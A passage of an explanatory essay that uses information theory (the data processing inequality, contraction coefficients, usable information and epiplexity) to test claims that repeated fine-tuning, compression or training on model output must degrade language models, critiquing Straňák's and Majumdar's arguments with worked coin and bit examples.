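# Must Repeated Fine-Tuning or Compression Degrade a Model? The Information-Theoretic Arguments and the Evidence

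## The claim and the information theory it uses

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. Developers usually go on to train a model further on new data, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, or use its output as training text for a successor. Some authors argue from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, that repeating these steps must degrade the models.

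According to the strong form of the argument, every update or compression loses some of the information in the weights, and these losses add up because nothing restores what was lost. The model needs that information to behave reliably, so on this argument its reliability must fall. Nobody disputes that a careless round of training can wreck a model, so the question is whether even a careful round must do so.

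Straňák (2026), in *Entropic Limits of Iterative Computation in Generative AI*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calls drift "mathematically inevitable" for any computing system that keeps transforming its own state with finite precision and no outside input. He exempts frozen weights and treats human feedback as outside input that breaks the chain of self-transformation. A looser version of the claim circulates about fine-tuning. j-wang (2025), sharing an article on the forum Hacker News, highlighted its contention that fine-tuning an advanced model means "overwriting existing knowledge", but agreed with only some of it. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related claim about values. It starts from a "Second Law of Intelligence", an analogy with thermodynamics, under which an AI system drifts from its intended goals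 unless people keep working to align it.

### What developers do to the weights

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller or narrower dataset. The training program shows the model examples, adjusts the weights slightly to make the wanted answers more likely, and repeats. Any weight may change, including those that older abilities depend on.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026), a survey, gives the usual reduction as from 16 or 32 bits to 8, 4 or even 2. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the number of possible patterns from 65,536 to 16, so many weights that used to differ round to the same value.

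Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output, and it can remove many of them. In *UniComp*, a comparison of compression methods, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested pruned models that had lost half their parameters.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student has its own weights and learns from the teacher's behaviour on the training text. Developers often combine methods by pruning a model and then training the pruned copy with the original as its teacher.

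The strong claim treats all of this as one process. There are four cases, and they differ in what changes and in what comes in from outside:

- Frozen weights: the developer releases the model and changes nothing. Conversations come and go, and the list of numbers stays as it was.
- Updates on outside data: the developer trains the model further on material that it did not produce, such as new documents, human corrections or the results of running code.
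- Training on the model's own output: the model, or its successor, learns from text that the model wrote, and nothing else enters.
- Making the model smaller: the developer quantizes, prunes or distils.

In practice these categories overlap. A developer who distils a model on fresh human text makes it smaller and also brings in outside information, meaning information about the task that comes from somewhere other than the model. Selecting among a model's outputs can bring in outside information too. The essay *ai cannibalism* gives the example of a person who picks one of 1,024 samples from an old model. The choice can add up to 10 bits (log₂ 1,024 = 10), so a model that learns from the chosen sample is no longer learning only from its own output.

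### Entropy, mutual information, divergence and chains

One coin is enough to show every quantity the argument needs.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a random outcome X, it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), the minimum average number of bits needed to record the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits because its outcome is more predictable.

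Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before learning Y and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose Ann flips a fair coin out of Bob's sight and tells him the result, but misreports one flip in ten. Bob has 1 bit of uncertainty before her report and 0.469 bits after it, so the report carries 0.531 bits of information about the coin.

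KL divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], measures how far one probability distribution, p, lies from another, q. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and a gambler believes it is fair, the divergence is 0.531 bits per flip. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains it as a measure of surprise: over n flips, the probability of results like those observed, calculated under the mistaken belief, is at most 2 to the power −nD. For 90 heads in 100 flips of a supposedly fair coin, that bound is about one in ten quadrillion. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q can change its value. If the gambler expects nine heads in ten and the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.737 bits per flip.

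The figure 0.531 appears twice because mutual information is the average divergence between what a person believes after a message and what they believed before it. Here, Ann's report moves Bob from even odds to nine-to-one odds.

A Markov chain is a sequence in which each stage depends on the past only through the stage just before it. Suppose Bob now passes Ann's report on to Carol, who neither saw the coin nor heard from Ann, and Bob also garbles one report in ten. The coin X, Ann's report Y and Bob's report Z form a Markov chain. Carol hears the wrong result 18% of the time, when exactly one of Ann and Bob makes an error, and Z carries only 0.320 bits about the coin. If Carol had also glimpsed the coin, what she knows would no longer be the end of a Markov chain.

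### The data processing inequality

The theorem behind the strong claim says that the drop from 0.531 to 0.320 could never have been a rise. For any Markov chain X → Y → Z,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

No later stage can hold more information about the source than an earlier stage. The proof that Chodrow gives needs only the chain rule, by which the information that Y and Z together carry about X comes to the same total in whichever order someone learns them:

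I(X;(Y,Z)) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;(Y,Z)) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The term I(X;Z|Y) is what Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. In a Markov chain it is zero, since everything Z has to do with X came through Y. Setting the two lines equal leaves

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z),

and mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

The last line gives both the inequality and the exact size of the loss, I(X;Y|Z), which is 0.211 bits for Bob and Carol. The loss is zero exactly when Z is still sufficient for X, meaning that someone who has Z would learn nothing more about X by looking at Y.

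Bob could pass on all 0.531 bits by repeating Ann word for word, or by reversing every report, saying "tails" whenever she says "heads". If he reverses them, Carol can still guess the coin as accurately as Bob as long as she knows his habit, but she will be wrong nine times in ten if she takes him at his word.

Detail can also be lost without losing information about the source. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) says that information disappears when different messages converge to the same message, as happens when different weights are rounded to the same value. But suppose Ann sometimes shouts and sometimes whispers, for reasons unrelated to the coin, and Bob writes down only the word. The volume can't be recovered from his note, but the note carries as much information about the coin as her voice did.

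The inequality (≤) therefore sets only an upper bound: a later stage can hold no more information about X than an earlier one, but it may hold as much. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) use it only as a bound in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, although they are sceptical that models can improve themselves in a closed loop. Proving a strict loss (<) at every step requires a separate argument that each step discards something about X that nothing else in the model preserves. For the theorem to apply at all, the steps must be shown to form a Markov chain, with no second route from the source to the later stage.

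### Total information and task-relevant information

Even a guaranteed loss of information may be harmless. Suppose a toy model's weights store ten independent fair bits. One is the answer to the only question users ever ask, and the other nine record accidents of the training data, such as which of two spellings a certain website used. If a developer compresses the model and keeps only the answer bit, the model loses 9 of its 10 bits of information but answers the question exactly as well as before.

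Run it the other way and the developer deletes only the answer bit. Nine bits out of ten survive. The model is now guessing.

Reliability therefore depends on task-relevant information, which is the mutual information between a model's weights and the correct answers to a stated task, under a stated distribution over possible tasks. In the toy model, it stays at 1 bit under the good compression and drops from 1 bit to 0 under the bad one. The data processing inequality also applies to this quantity, with the correct answers as the source X, so changing the weights without outside information cannot increase it but may leave it unchanged.

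Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) write in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that only a small subset of a real network's weights matters. If changing some weights leaves the model's loss (its error score on the task) unchanged, those weights hold no information about the task, and a developer can store them coarsely, prune them or replace them with random numbers. They therefore measure the information in the weights by how much disturbance the weights can take before the loss rises.

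Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that language models learn by lossy compression, keeping only the information in their training data that is relevant to their objective. If so, a model with less total information can be the better one, which is a problem for any argument that counts every lost bit as damage.

The information in a model's weights can also be confused with the storage they take up. Finn's *In search of wasted bits* examines how many of the 16 bits commonly used to store a weight actually carry information. If some values occur far more often than others, the entropy per weight is below 16 bits, and a program can compress the file and later restore every weight exactly. Rate-distortion theory, discussed later, deals with how few bits are enough when some error is acceptable.

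### What "information loss" leaves open

A claim that a model has lost information is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the range of possibilities, and who is reading the information.

A claim that a model has degraded must first specify the task, because the same operation can spare one task and damage another. When von Rad and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with GPTQ, the model kept 99.92% of its original score on tests of knowledge and 81.20% on tests of reasoning. Test scores are not mutual information, but these show that the model's loss depended on the kind of test, so an average over both kinds would not describe either one accurately.

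The range of possibilities is less obvious, and more arguments go wrong because of it. Mutual information is defined between random quantities, but a finished model's weights are fixed, and so are the facts about the world. The capital of France is Paris with probability 1, which has an entropy of zero, so strictly speaking no set of weights carries any information about it. Talking about such information only makes sense if we imagine a range of worlds in which the capital differs and the training data differs with it. If the capital could have been any of 1,024 equally likely towns, weights that always yield the right one carry 10 bits about it, but the same weights carry only 1 bit if the possibilities were just Paris and Lyon, equally likely.

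*The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance* (2019) does this formally. It defines Shannon mutual information between weights and data only after assuming a probability distribution over datasets and treating the weights as a random function of the dataset drawn. The choice of distribution is partly arbitrary, so any figure for "bits lost" is too.

Shannon's definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power who knows all the relevant probabilities, like Carol when she knows that Bob reverses everything. For a reader who could try every key, an encrypted message carries as much information about its contents as the plain text does, but it is noise to everyone else. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a quantity for readers with limited computing power. The data processing inequality doesn't hold for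 this quantity, because decrypting a message is processing that creates usable information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar result for a reader who is still learning the probabilities from data. Its example is BERT, an early language model that converts a sentence into numbers. These numbers contain no more information about any task than the sentence did, but they are much more useful to other programs.

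Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at board games by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its input was a short set of rules and a short training algorithm, so by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, a conclusion they regard as plainly wrong. The theorem remains true of the quantity it describes, but that quantity can stay the same while a model gets far better at its task.

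It can also stay the same while the model gets worse. A user gets only what the model's own fixed computation can extract from the weights when it turns a prompt into an answer. A researcher can sometimes recover more by training a second program to inspect the weights, or by briefly retraining the model to see whether an old skill returns. An answer that the model no longer gives may therefore still be in its weights, in which case the failure is suppression. If no method can recover the answer, the failure is erasure.

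## What the data processing inequality proves about repeated training

Straňák's preprint gets from the data processing inequality to a predicted rate of decay in a few steps, so readers can see where its strong claim goes beyond the theorem. It is mainly about models trained on text written by other models, but its conclusion extends to computing systems in general.

### From a chain to a rate of decay

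Straňák treats a generative model as a noisy communication channel. X is the original training data, Y₁ is text that the first model generates, Y₂ is text from a second model that learned only from Y₁, and so on. The sequence is therefore a Markov chain:

X → Y₁ → Y₂ → … → Yₙ

Applying the inequality once per link gives

I(X;Yₙ) ≤ I(X;Yₙ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ I(X;Y₁).

This is correct as long as every new model starts from untrained weights. If a developer starts the second model from weights already trained on X, those weights give it another source of information about X, and Y₂ may contain more information about X than Y₁ did.

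The next equation is the one that makes the loss certain:

I(X;Yᵢ₊₁) = I(X;Yᵢ) − δᵢ, with δᵢ > 0.

The inequality proves only that δᵢ ≥ 0. Straňák assumes that δᵢ > 0 and cites four sources of loss to support this: rounding, random sampling, activation functions and limited capacity.

Rounding, random sampling and activation functions don't necessarily lose information about X. Rounding can destroy information the first time, but rounding weights again to the same grid changes nothing. Random sampling raises H(Y|X), the variety in the output that the original data doesn't account for. But I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), and both terms can rise together. For example, ending every answer with a random digit adds 3.3 bits to each term and leaves I(X;Y) unchanged. Activation functions are simple formulas applied between a network's layers. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero, but the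 network keeps the information if it also feeds the same number, with its sign reversed, to a second unit.

An appendix to the preprint gives a proof for limited capacity. Straňák starts from a learning-theory bound on how far a model's approximation can lie from the true distribution, and concludes that a small gap between the two causes only a bounded change in mutual information. This is an upper bound on the loss, so it cannot show that the loss is above zero. From the same argument, he concludes that the loss shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the model's capacity, and estimates it at about 10⁻⁴ per generation for a model with 100 million parameters.

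His headline prediction is of a far larger loss, with information decaying as e^(−λi) over i generations and λ between 0.2 and 0.4. At those rates, each generation loses 18% to 33% of the remaining information, and 2% to 14% is left after ten generations. The preprint doesn't derive this range, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix. Straňák estimates that architecture causes more than 30% of all the loss, so by his own figures the total should stay below about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per generation. He gives no unit, but if he means bits, a loss that small would be 18% of the information only if the text held less than two thousandths of a bit about the original data. In the main text he also expects more complex models to decay faster, but in the appendix the loss shrinks as capacity grows.

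Straňák also gives a threshold: keeping more than 70% of the information "may require" training data that is more than 70% original. He attributes this to a preliminary analysis, which he does not present.

Both figures predate the April 2026 version. Straňák (2025) gave them in *Lossy Loops* without the caveat he has since added, that the ranges are hypotheses and need to be measured. He weakens his claims further in the abstract of the version since published in the journal *Symmetry*, where he writes of "qualitative predictions" and no longer names architecture as the main source of loss.

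### The "AI Theorem"

The April preprint also contains a broader claim, which Straňák calls the AI Theorem and had introduced a month earlier in *All You May Need Is the AI Theorem* (2026). The claim is that any closed computing system with finite precision and limited capacity must drift. After a finite number of steps, accumulated error supposedly outweighs whatever information the state retains about its starting point, and in the limit the output is indistinguishable from noise.

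As a mathematical statement, this claim is false. A program that holds eight bits and reverses their order at every step meets all the conditions, and after a million steps the original eight bits are still there. Straňák himself calls the claim a "conceptual stability principle rather than a formal mathematical theorem". Such a principle may be a useful warning, but it cannot support his statement elsewhere in the preprint that drift is mathematically inevitable.

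His exemption for frozen weights matters more for deployed models. He restricts the decay to the "transient computational trajectory", the intermediate results a model produces as it generates. So even if the theorem is true, a model loses nothing from one month to the next if its developer leaves the weights alone. He even calls frozen parameters "an entropic necessity". The earlier preprint recommended nearly the opposite, an architecture with local updates and "dynamic weights" to reduce drift.

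Straňák's other exception is human feedback. He writes the repaired sequence as X → Y₁ → H → Y₂, where H is a human evaluation. Read literally, this is a longer Markov chain, so Y₂ cannot contain more information about X than Y₁ does. Feedback helps because the evaluator knows things that did not come from Y₁, so the diagram needs a second arrow from the world into H.

### "Cannot rise" is weaker than "must fall"

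Even a training loop without human involvement may preserve all the information that matters. In the earlier example, a country's capital could have been any of 1,024 towns. If the first model names the right town in every article it writes, a second model can learn the name and repeat it, and so can the hundredth. All 10 bits about the capital then survive, even if the rest of the text degrades.

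A loss at every step also doesn't have to add up to much. Suppose a line of models starts with 10 bits about some question and loses 1 bit in the first generation, half a bit in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. Straňák's strict equation holds throughout, yet the models never fall to 8 bits. Decay towards zero requires a stronger condition, such as every step removing at least a fixed fraction of what is left. Some kinds of random noise do this, but proving it takes assumptions about the noise that are not part of the data processing inequality.

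Straňák writes that the inequality gives "a quantitative lower bound on the rate of decay". The lower bound it gives is zero.

### The bound when new data comes in

Most fine-tuning uses material that the model did not write, which changes the chain itself. Let T be the correct answer to some question, W₀ the weights before an update, D₁ the new data and W₁ the weights afterwards. The training program computes W₁ from W₀ and D₁, along with random choices, such as the order of the examples, that have nothing to do with T. The Markov chain is therefore T → (W₀, D₁) → W₁. The inequality gives I(T;W₁) ≤ I(T;(W₀,D₁)), and the chain rule splits the right-hand side in two:

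I(T;W₁) ≤ I(T;W₀) + I(T;D₁|W₀)

The last term is the information about T that the new data adds beyond what the old weights contain. When it is above zero, the updated model may contain more information about T than the old one did.

Suppose T is whether a museum opens on Mondays, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The weights store one bit about it, which is right 90% of the time. An update then randomly flips that bit 5% of the time. The stored answer is now right 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05), and its information about T drops from 0.53 to 0.42 bits. The museum then provides a new label that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the model's. The label alone carries 0.71 bits about T, so if training stores it, the weights hold at least that much, whatever the update did to the old bit.

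| What the weights hold | Best guess is right | Information about T |
|---|---|---|
| The original bit | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| The bit after a careless update | 86% | 0.42 bits |
| The fresh label alone | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| The original bit and the label | 95% | 0.83 bits |

The last row gives the most information the bound allows when the label arrives before any damage, which is 0.53 bits from the old weights plus 0.30 from the label. The best guess is still the label, even when the old weights disagree with it, but comparing the two shows when to doubt that guess. The label is right more than 99% of the time when they agree and only 68% of the time when they disagree.

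The bound allows outside data to improve a model but does not guarantee that it will. If the new label had been right only 60% of the time and training had overwritten the old bit with it, the model's information would have dropped from 0.53 bits to 0.03.

The same formula covers the other ways of changing a model. If the weights are frozen, W₁ equals W₀. If the model wrote D₁ without outside help, D₁ adds no information beyond what W₀ contains, so the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the original inequality. The same is true of rounding the weights without consulting any data. Over many updates, the ceiling is the information in the first weights plus whatever each new batch adds to those weights and the earlier batches. The number of updates does not itself affect this ceiling.

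The strong claim partly holds when developers fine-tune on data that has no bearing on an older task, as they often do. Medical notes, for example, add nothing about chess, so for chess questions the last term is zero even though the data comes from outside. After such an update, the model's information about chess can stay the same or fall, but it cannot rise. Whether it must fall depends on how much capacity the weights have and what the new training overwrites.

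### Computation can make information usable

All these bounds measure information that an ideal reader could extract. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objects in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that this leaves out most of what makes training on model output worthwhile. No one can run the best possible inference on a dataset, so what a developer gets from the data depends on how much computation they use. His example is Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human. The rules of chess already determine everything in transcripts of its games, but a language model trained on those transcripts can learn to play fairly good fast chess without searching through moves. In Gwern's account, the transcripts give the model the results of computation that Stockfish has already done.

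He applies the same reasoning to a model that generates several answers, picks the best and trains on it. A simplified example shows how this can raise accuracy without any outside information about the answers. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and each sample is right with probability 0.6 on 70% of them and 0.4 on the other 30%. Its overall accuracy is 54%. The model then draws five independent samples per question, takes a majority vote and trains on the result. Accuracy rises from 60% to 68% on the first group of questions and falls from 40% to 32% on the second. If training reproduces the votes faithfully, many rounds of this push the two groups towards 100% and 0%, and overall accuracy towards 70%. The better answers were already implicit in the original weights, and a user could have obtained them by drawing more samples and taking the majority vote.

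*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* puts this idea in formal terms. Its authors, Xu and colleagues, first choose a set V of prediction methods that a reader can actually use. They then define the reader's remaining uncertainty about an answer Y, given evidence X, as the lowest average surprise that any method in V achieves:

H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of −log f[x](y).

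Here f[x](y) is the probability that method f gives to the answer y after seeing x. Usable information is the drop in uncertainty that the evidence brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where ∅ means no evidence. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the evidence can raise it.

Two stored bits are enough to show the effect. Let A be a random bit, and let B equal the correct answer if A is 0 and the opposite of the correct answer if A is 1. Together, A and B determine the answer, so they carry 1 bit of information about it. A reader who can look at only one of them learns nothing about the answer, because each bit alone is independent of it. If a program computes the answer from A and B and stores it in place of B, the limited reader goes from 0 usable bits to 1. Running the program backwards removes the usable bit, but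 the mutual information between the stored bits and the answer is 1 bit throughout.

*Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, explains that such gains are consistent with the data processing inequality because processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

Usable information is defined relative to a chosen question. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much there is to learn from a dataset before anyone has chosen one. They describe the data in two parts, a program that predicts it and the corrections needed where the prediction is wrong. Among all programs that run within some limit on computation, they take the one that minimizes the combined length of the two parts. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity. The length of the corrections is its time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks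 random to a reader with that much computing power. A file of random passwords has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a plain colour gradient has little of either. Photographs of animals have a lot of epiplexity, but not after their pixels are shuffled.

A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a model on the data and plot its error as it learns. The estimate is the area between that curve and the final error. If the error starts at 5 bits per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), falls in a straight line over 1,000 tokens to 3 bits per token, and then stays there, the area is 1,000 bits.

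Unlike Shannon's measure, epiplexity can grow through computation by a fixed program. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. A reader with unlimited computing power could run the rules, but one with less does better by learning which shapes emerge and how they move, which is more than the rules spell out. On this account, a model can learn more from synthetic data than went into generating it. They also found that their estimates track how well training transfers to unfamiliar tasks. However, they warn that epiplexity does not measure whether the learned structure is relevant to any particular task. A high value therefore cannot show that an update left a given skill intact.

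### A closed loop with no verifier

Defenders of the strong claim can accept these objections and still point to a case the objections do not refute, in which a language model writes essays and its successors learn only from that output, with no human, fresh data or verifier. Straňák's Markov chain then holds, so information about the original data cannot increase. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero can improve by themselves because the rules determine who won and every update uses that result, but the essay-writing model has no comparable signal.

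Without a verifier, the majority vote reinforced the answers the model already gave most often, right or wrong, and accuracy stopped rising at 70%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) cites a similar pattern on tests of mathematics and programming. As a model draws more samples, the chance that at least one is right keeps rising, but the accuracy of a majority vote levels off because the model cannot distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

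Usable information is also capped at the mutual information, for a reader who can already state the right odds without any evidence. More computing can close the gap between the two, but it can't recover information that the whole chain has lost. This distinction matters most for facts that nobody can work out. A model that has forgotten a chess opening may rediscover it from the rules, but once a person's date of birth is gone from every copy of the weights and the text, only an outside source can restore it.

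This reply shows that a sealed loop can't gain information. Showing that it must lose information requires a further argument about how the models learn, and such an argument exists for some simple models. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* describes a study of exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the bell curve. These models always collapse under standard training on only their own output, but adding a single outside data point prevents this. The theory and experiments on model collapse address how far this result applies to language models.

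### A ceiling on answers

Majumdar uses the same inequality for a different purpose, in a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. His subject is how reliably a model can infer the wanted output from a prompt. X now stands for the prompt and Y for the output the user wants. He defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y),

the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt resolves. Suppose a user wants an assistant to book one of four equally likely restaurants and writes only "the Italian one", which fits two of them. The choice has 2 bits of uncertainty, the prompt supplies 1, and R* is 0.5.

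By Majumdar's Theorem 1, no model can exceed this ceiling. The model receives only the prompt, forms an internal representation of it, and generates its output Ŷ from that representation, so by the data processing inequality I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). A larger model cannot raise the ceiling, but adding information to the prompt can. If the user wants the Italian restaurant nearer the office, and the message also identifies which of the two that is, R* rises to 1. Majumdar separates this resolvable part of the gap from a subjective part, as in creative writing, where no extra context would settle which output is correct.

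The theorem has a gap in how it treats world knowledge. Majumdar counts missing world knowledge as context that the model never observes, but a trained model has some of that knowledge in its weights. If training has taught the assistant which restaurant this user prefers, it can exceed a ceiling calculated from the prompt alone. To account for this, the ceiling would have to include both the prompt and the weights as sources. An update could then raise or lower it, depending on what the update brought in.

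Majumdar defines R* in terms of the task alone. The formula doesn't include the model's weights or how many times they have been changed, so a model has the same ceiling after its hundredth update as after its first. The theorem supports the view that no model can be perfectly reliable when the request is ambiguous, but it gives no reason to expect a model to get worse.

His Proposition 2 does describe a risk of error that grows with the length of the answer. A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on those before it, so an early mistake can lead to others. If each token has at least probability ε of making the answer irreversibly wrong, the chance that an answer of L tokens avoids this is at most e^(−εL). With ε at 1%, that chance is at most about 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1 in 20,000 for 1,000 tokens.

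As printed, the proposition assumes an error rate of at most ε, which even a model that makes no errors would satisfy. The conclusion needs a rate of at least ε. The claim that mistakes make further mistakes more likely relies on Pinsker's inequality, which sets a maximum distance between two distributions for a given KL divergence, but the proof uses it as if it set a minimum. Mistakes may well have this effect, but this argument doesn't prove it. The simple formula also leaves out models that notice and correct their mistakes.

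Even in its corrected form, L counts the tokens in one answer. The count restarts from zero with each new answer while the weights stay the same, so a model's position on this curve doesn't depend on how long it has been in service. Majumdar separately argues that fine-tuning makes a model lose some of its other skills, but that argument relies on the limited capacity of the weights, not on the reliability ceiling.

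## Theorems for noisy updates that lose information at every step

Strong data processing inequalities are theorems showing that some kinds of random noise remove at least a fixed fraction of the remaining information at every step. They guarantee a minimum rate of decay, which Straňák's argument did not, but only under conditions that most fine-tuning does not meet.

### The contraction coefficient

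Let X be a model's weights before an update, Y the weights afterwards, and U anything the weights may carry information about, such as the answer to a question. If U affects Y only through X, the ordinary inequality gives I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X). The strong version adds a factor:

I(U;Y) ≤ η · I(U;X), with η < 1.

The smallest η for which this always holds is the update's contraction coefficient. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, express it as the largest value that I(U;Y)/I(U;X) can take, over every source U and every way of storing it in the weights. An update with η = 0.9 therefore destroys at least a tenth of the information about any source. At most 0.9ⁿ of the information survives n such updates, so less than half is left after seven. If the updates differ, the product of their coefficients bounds the fraction that survives.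 This product can level off above zero if the noise dies away and the coefficients approach 1 fast enough.

A simpler test, due to the mathematician Roland Dobrushin, compares the distributions of results that one update can produce from two different starting points. Dobrushin's coefficient is the largest total variation distance between the two distributions, over all pairs of starting points. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no results in common. The coefficient is never smaller than η, and if either equals 1, so does the other. A guaranteed rate of loss thus requires that any two starting models could end up with the same weights. If a developer freezes even one layer and trains the rest, the condition fails because that layer keeps its contents in full, and the coefficient for the whole model is 1.

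Contraction also reduces errors. Polyanskiy and Wu cite work by Boyen and Koller on programs that track a hidden, changing quantity and have to approximate their estimate at every step. Each approximation adds an error, but each step also shrinks the effect of earlier errors. With a coefficient of 0.96, the total never exceeds 25 times the error of a single step, since 1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … = 25. So proving that old information fades at a steady rate does not show that errors grow without limit.

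### One stored bit and five copies

Suppose the weights store one fair bit, and each update flips it with probability p = 0.01. Polyanskiy and Wu give the coefficient for this case as (1 − 2p)², which is 0.9604. After 50 updates, at most 0.9604⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13 bits survive. The actual amount is about 0.10 bits, because the stored bit is wrong whenever the number of flips is odd, which has a 32% probability after 50 updates.

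If five copies are stored, each flips independently, and all five are reset to the majority value after every update, that value changes only when at least three copies flip in the same update. This happens about once in 100,000 updates, so about 0.99 bits are left after 50 updates.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority, per update | Information after 50 updates | Updates until 0.10 bits are left |
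|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.10 bits | 50 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 0.89 bits | 1,700 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 bits | 51,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | over 0.9999 bits | 41 million |

Loss is still certain in the limit for any fixed number of copies, but the amount of redundancy determines whether it takes 50 updates or 41 million. The repair restores a damaged copy from the others, without outside information. The strong claim rests on the assumption that nothing inside a model can make up for a loss, which leaves out this kind of repair.

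The calculation assumes that the copies flip independently and that the vote itself is free of errors. If one update flips all five copies together, they give no more protection than a single copy. This could happen in fine-tuning, because a training step changes many weights at once to fit the new data, rather than changing them at random.

When noise affects each copy independently, Polyanskiy and Wu describe a general bound, which they trace to Evans and Schulman's work on circuits built from noisy parts. If each copy is deleted with probability 1 − η, the chance that at least one remains is an upper limit on the coefficient of the whole set. For five copies this limit is 1 − 0.0396⁵, about one ten-millionth below 1, so the theorem guarantees the loss of half the information only after about seven million updates. The majority vote loses that much far sooner, but the bound applies to every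 possible way of storing and repairing the bit.

New data also changes the calculation. If each update to the single copy brings in 0.04 bits of outside information about the same answer before the noise is added, the weights can hold at most 0.9604 times the sum of the old information and the new. Over many updates, this upper limit converges to about 0.97 bits, so the theorem no longer implies that the information must disappear.

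### Training with added noise

*Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (Wang, Gao and Calmon, 2021) applies strong inequalities to actual training procedures. In each step, the program computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error on the current examples fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction and adds random noise to them. If the result falls outside a permitted region, the program moves it to the nearest point inside.

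Suppose the program uses a training example Z only once, at step t. Z, the weights after step t and all later weights then form a Markov chain, and

I(Z;W_T) ≤ I(Z;W_t) · δ_{t+1} · δ_{t+2} · … · δ_T,

where W_T stands for the final weights and each δ is an upper bound on the contraction coefficient of one later step. Information about early examples fades as training goes on. Wang and colleagues regard this as good news. They want to explain why models do well on examples they have never seen, and the less the weights reveal about one training example, the less they can be overfitted to it.

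For Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, they obtain

δ = 1 − 2Q(D/2σ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds x. D is the diameter of the set of points the weights can occupy just before the noise arrives. That set is slightly wider than the permitted region, because a gradient step can carry the weights outside it. Everything depends on the ratio D/σ:

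| D/σ | Bound on the coefficient | Steps that guarantee the loss of half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.9973 | 257 |
| 10 | 0.9999994 | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 4.5 × 10²² |

At a ratio of 10, a run of 10,000 steps must remove at least 0.6% of the information. It may remove much more, since the formula gives only an upper limit on how much survives.

The ratio also grows with the size of the model. If each of the eight billion weights in Llama-3.1-8B ranges over an interval only 2σ wide, the noise nearly swamps each weight, but the diameter of the whole region is 2σ times the square root of eight billion, or about 179,000σ. The bound then guarantees the loss of half the information only after a number of steps that has more than a billion digits. As with the five copies, a single bit spread over all the weights is easy to read back even when each weight alone is almost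 unreadable. A fact that depends on only a few weights could still vanish within a handful of steps without violating the bound.

To prove the decay, Wang and colleagues also assume that gradients have a maximum size, that the region is bounded, and that the program never uses the same example twice. They show that the information goes to zero in the long run if the noise never falls below some minimum strength. Their result for a variant that reuses examples and may output any combination of its earlier weights, such as their average, has no decay factor. They explain that if the output includes all the earlier versions of the weights, it still contains the information that was in each one. The same reasoning applies when a developer keeps old versions on disk.

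Reuse on its own leads to a balance, with each new appearance of an example renewing its influence and noise wearing that influence down. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, bound how well anyone could tell from the final weights whether one training record had been swapped for another. Let θ be the contraction coefficient of the noise, and let the record appear in a fraction p of the batches (the small groups of examples that training uses one after another). For a total variation distance, their bound settles at

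pθ / (1 − (1 − p)θ).

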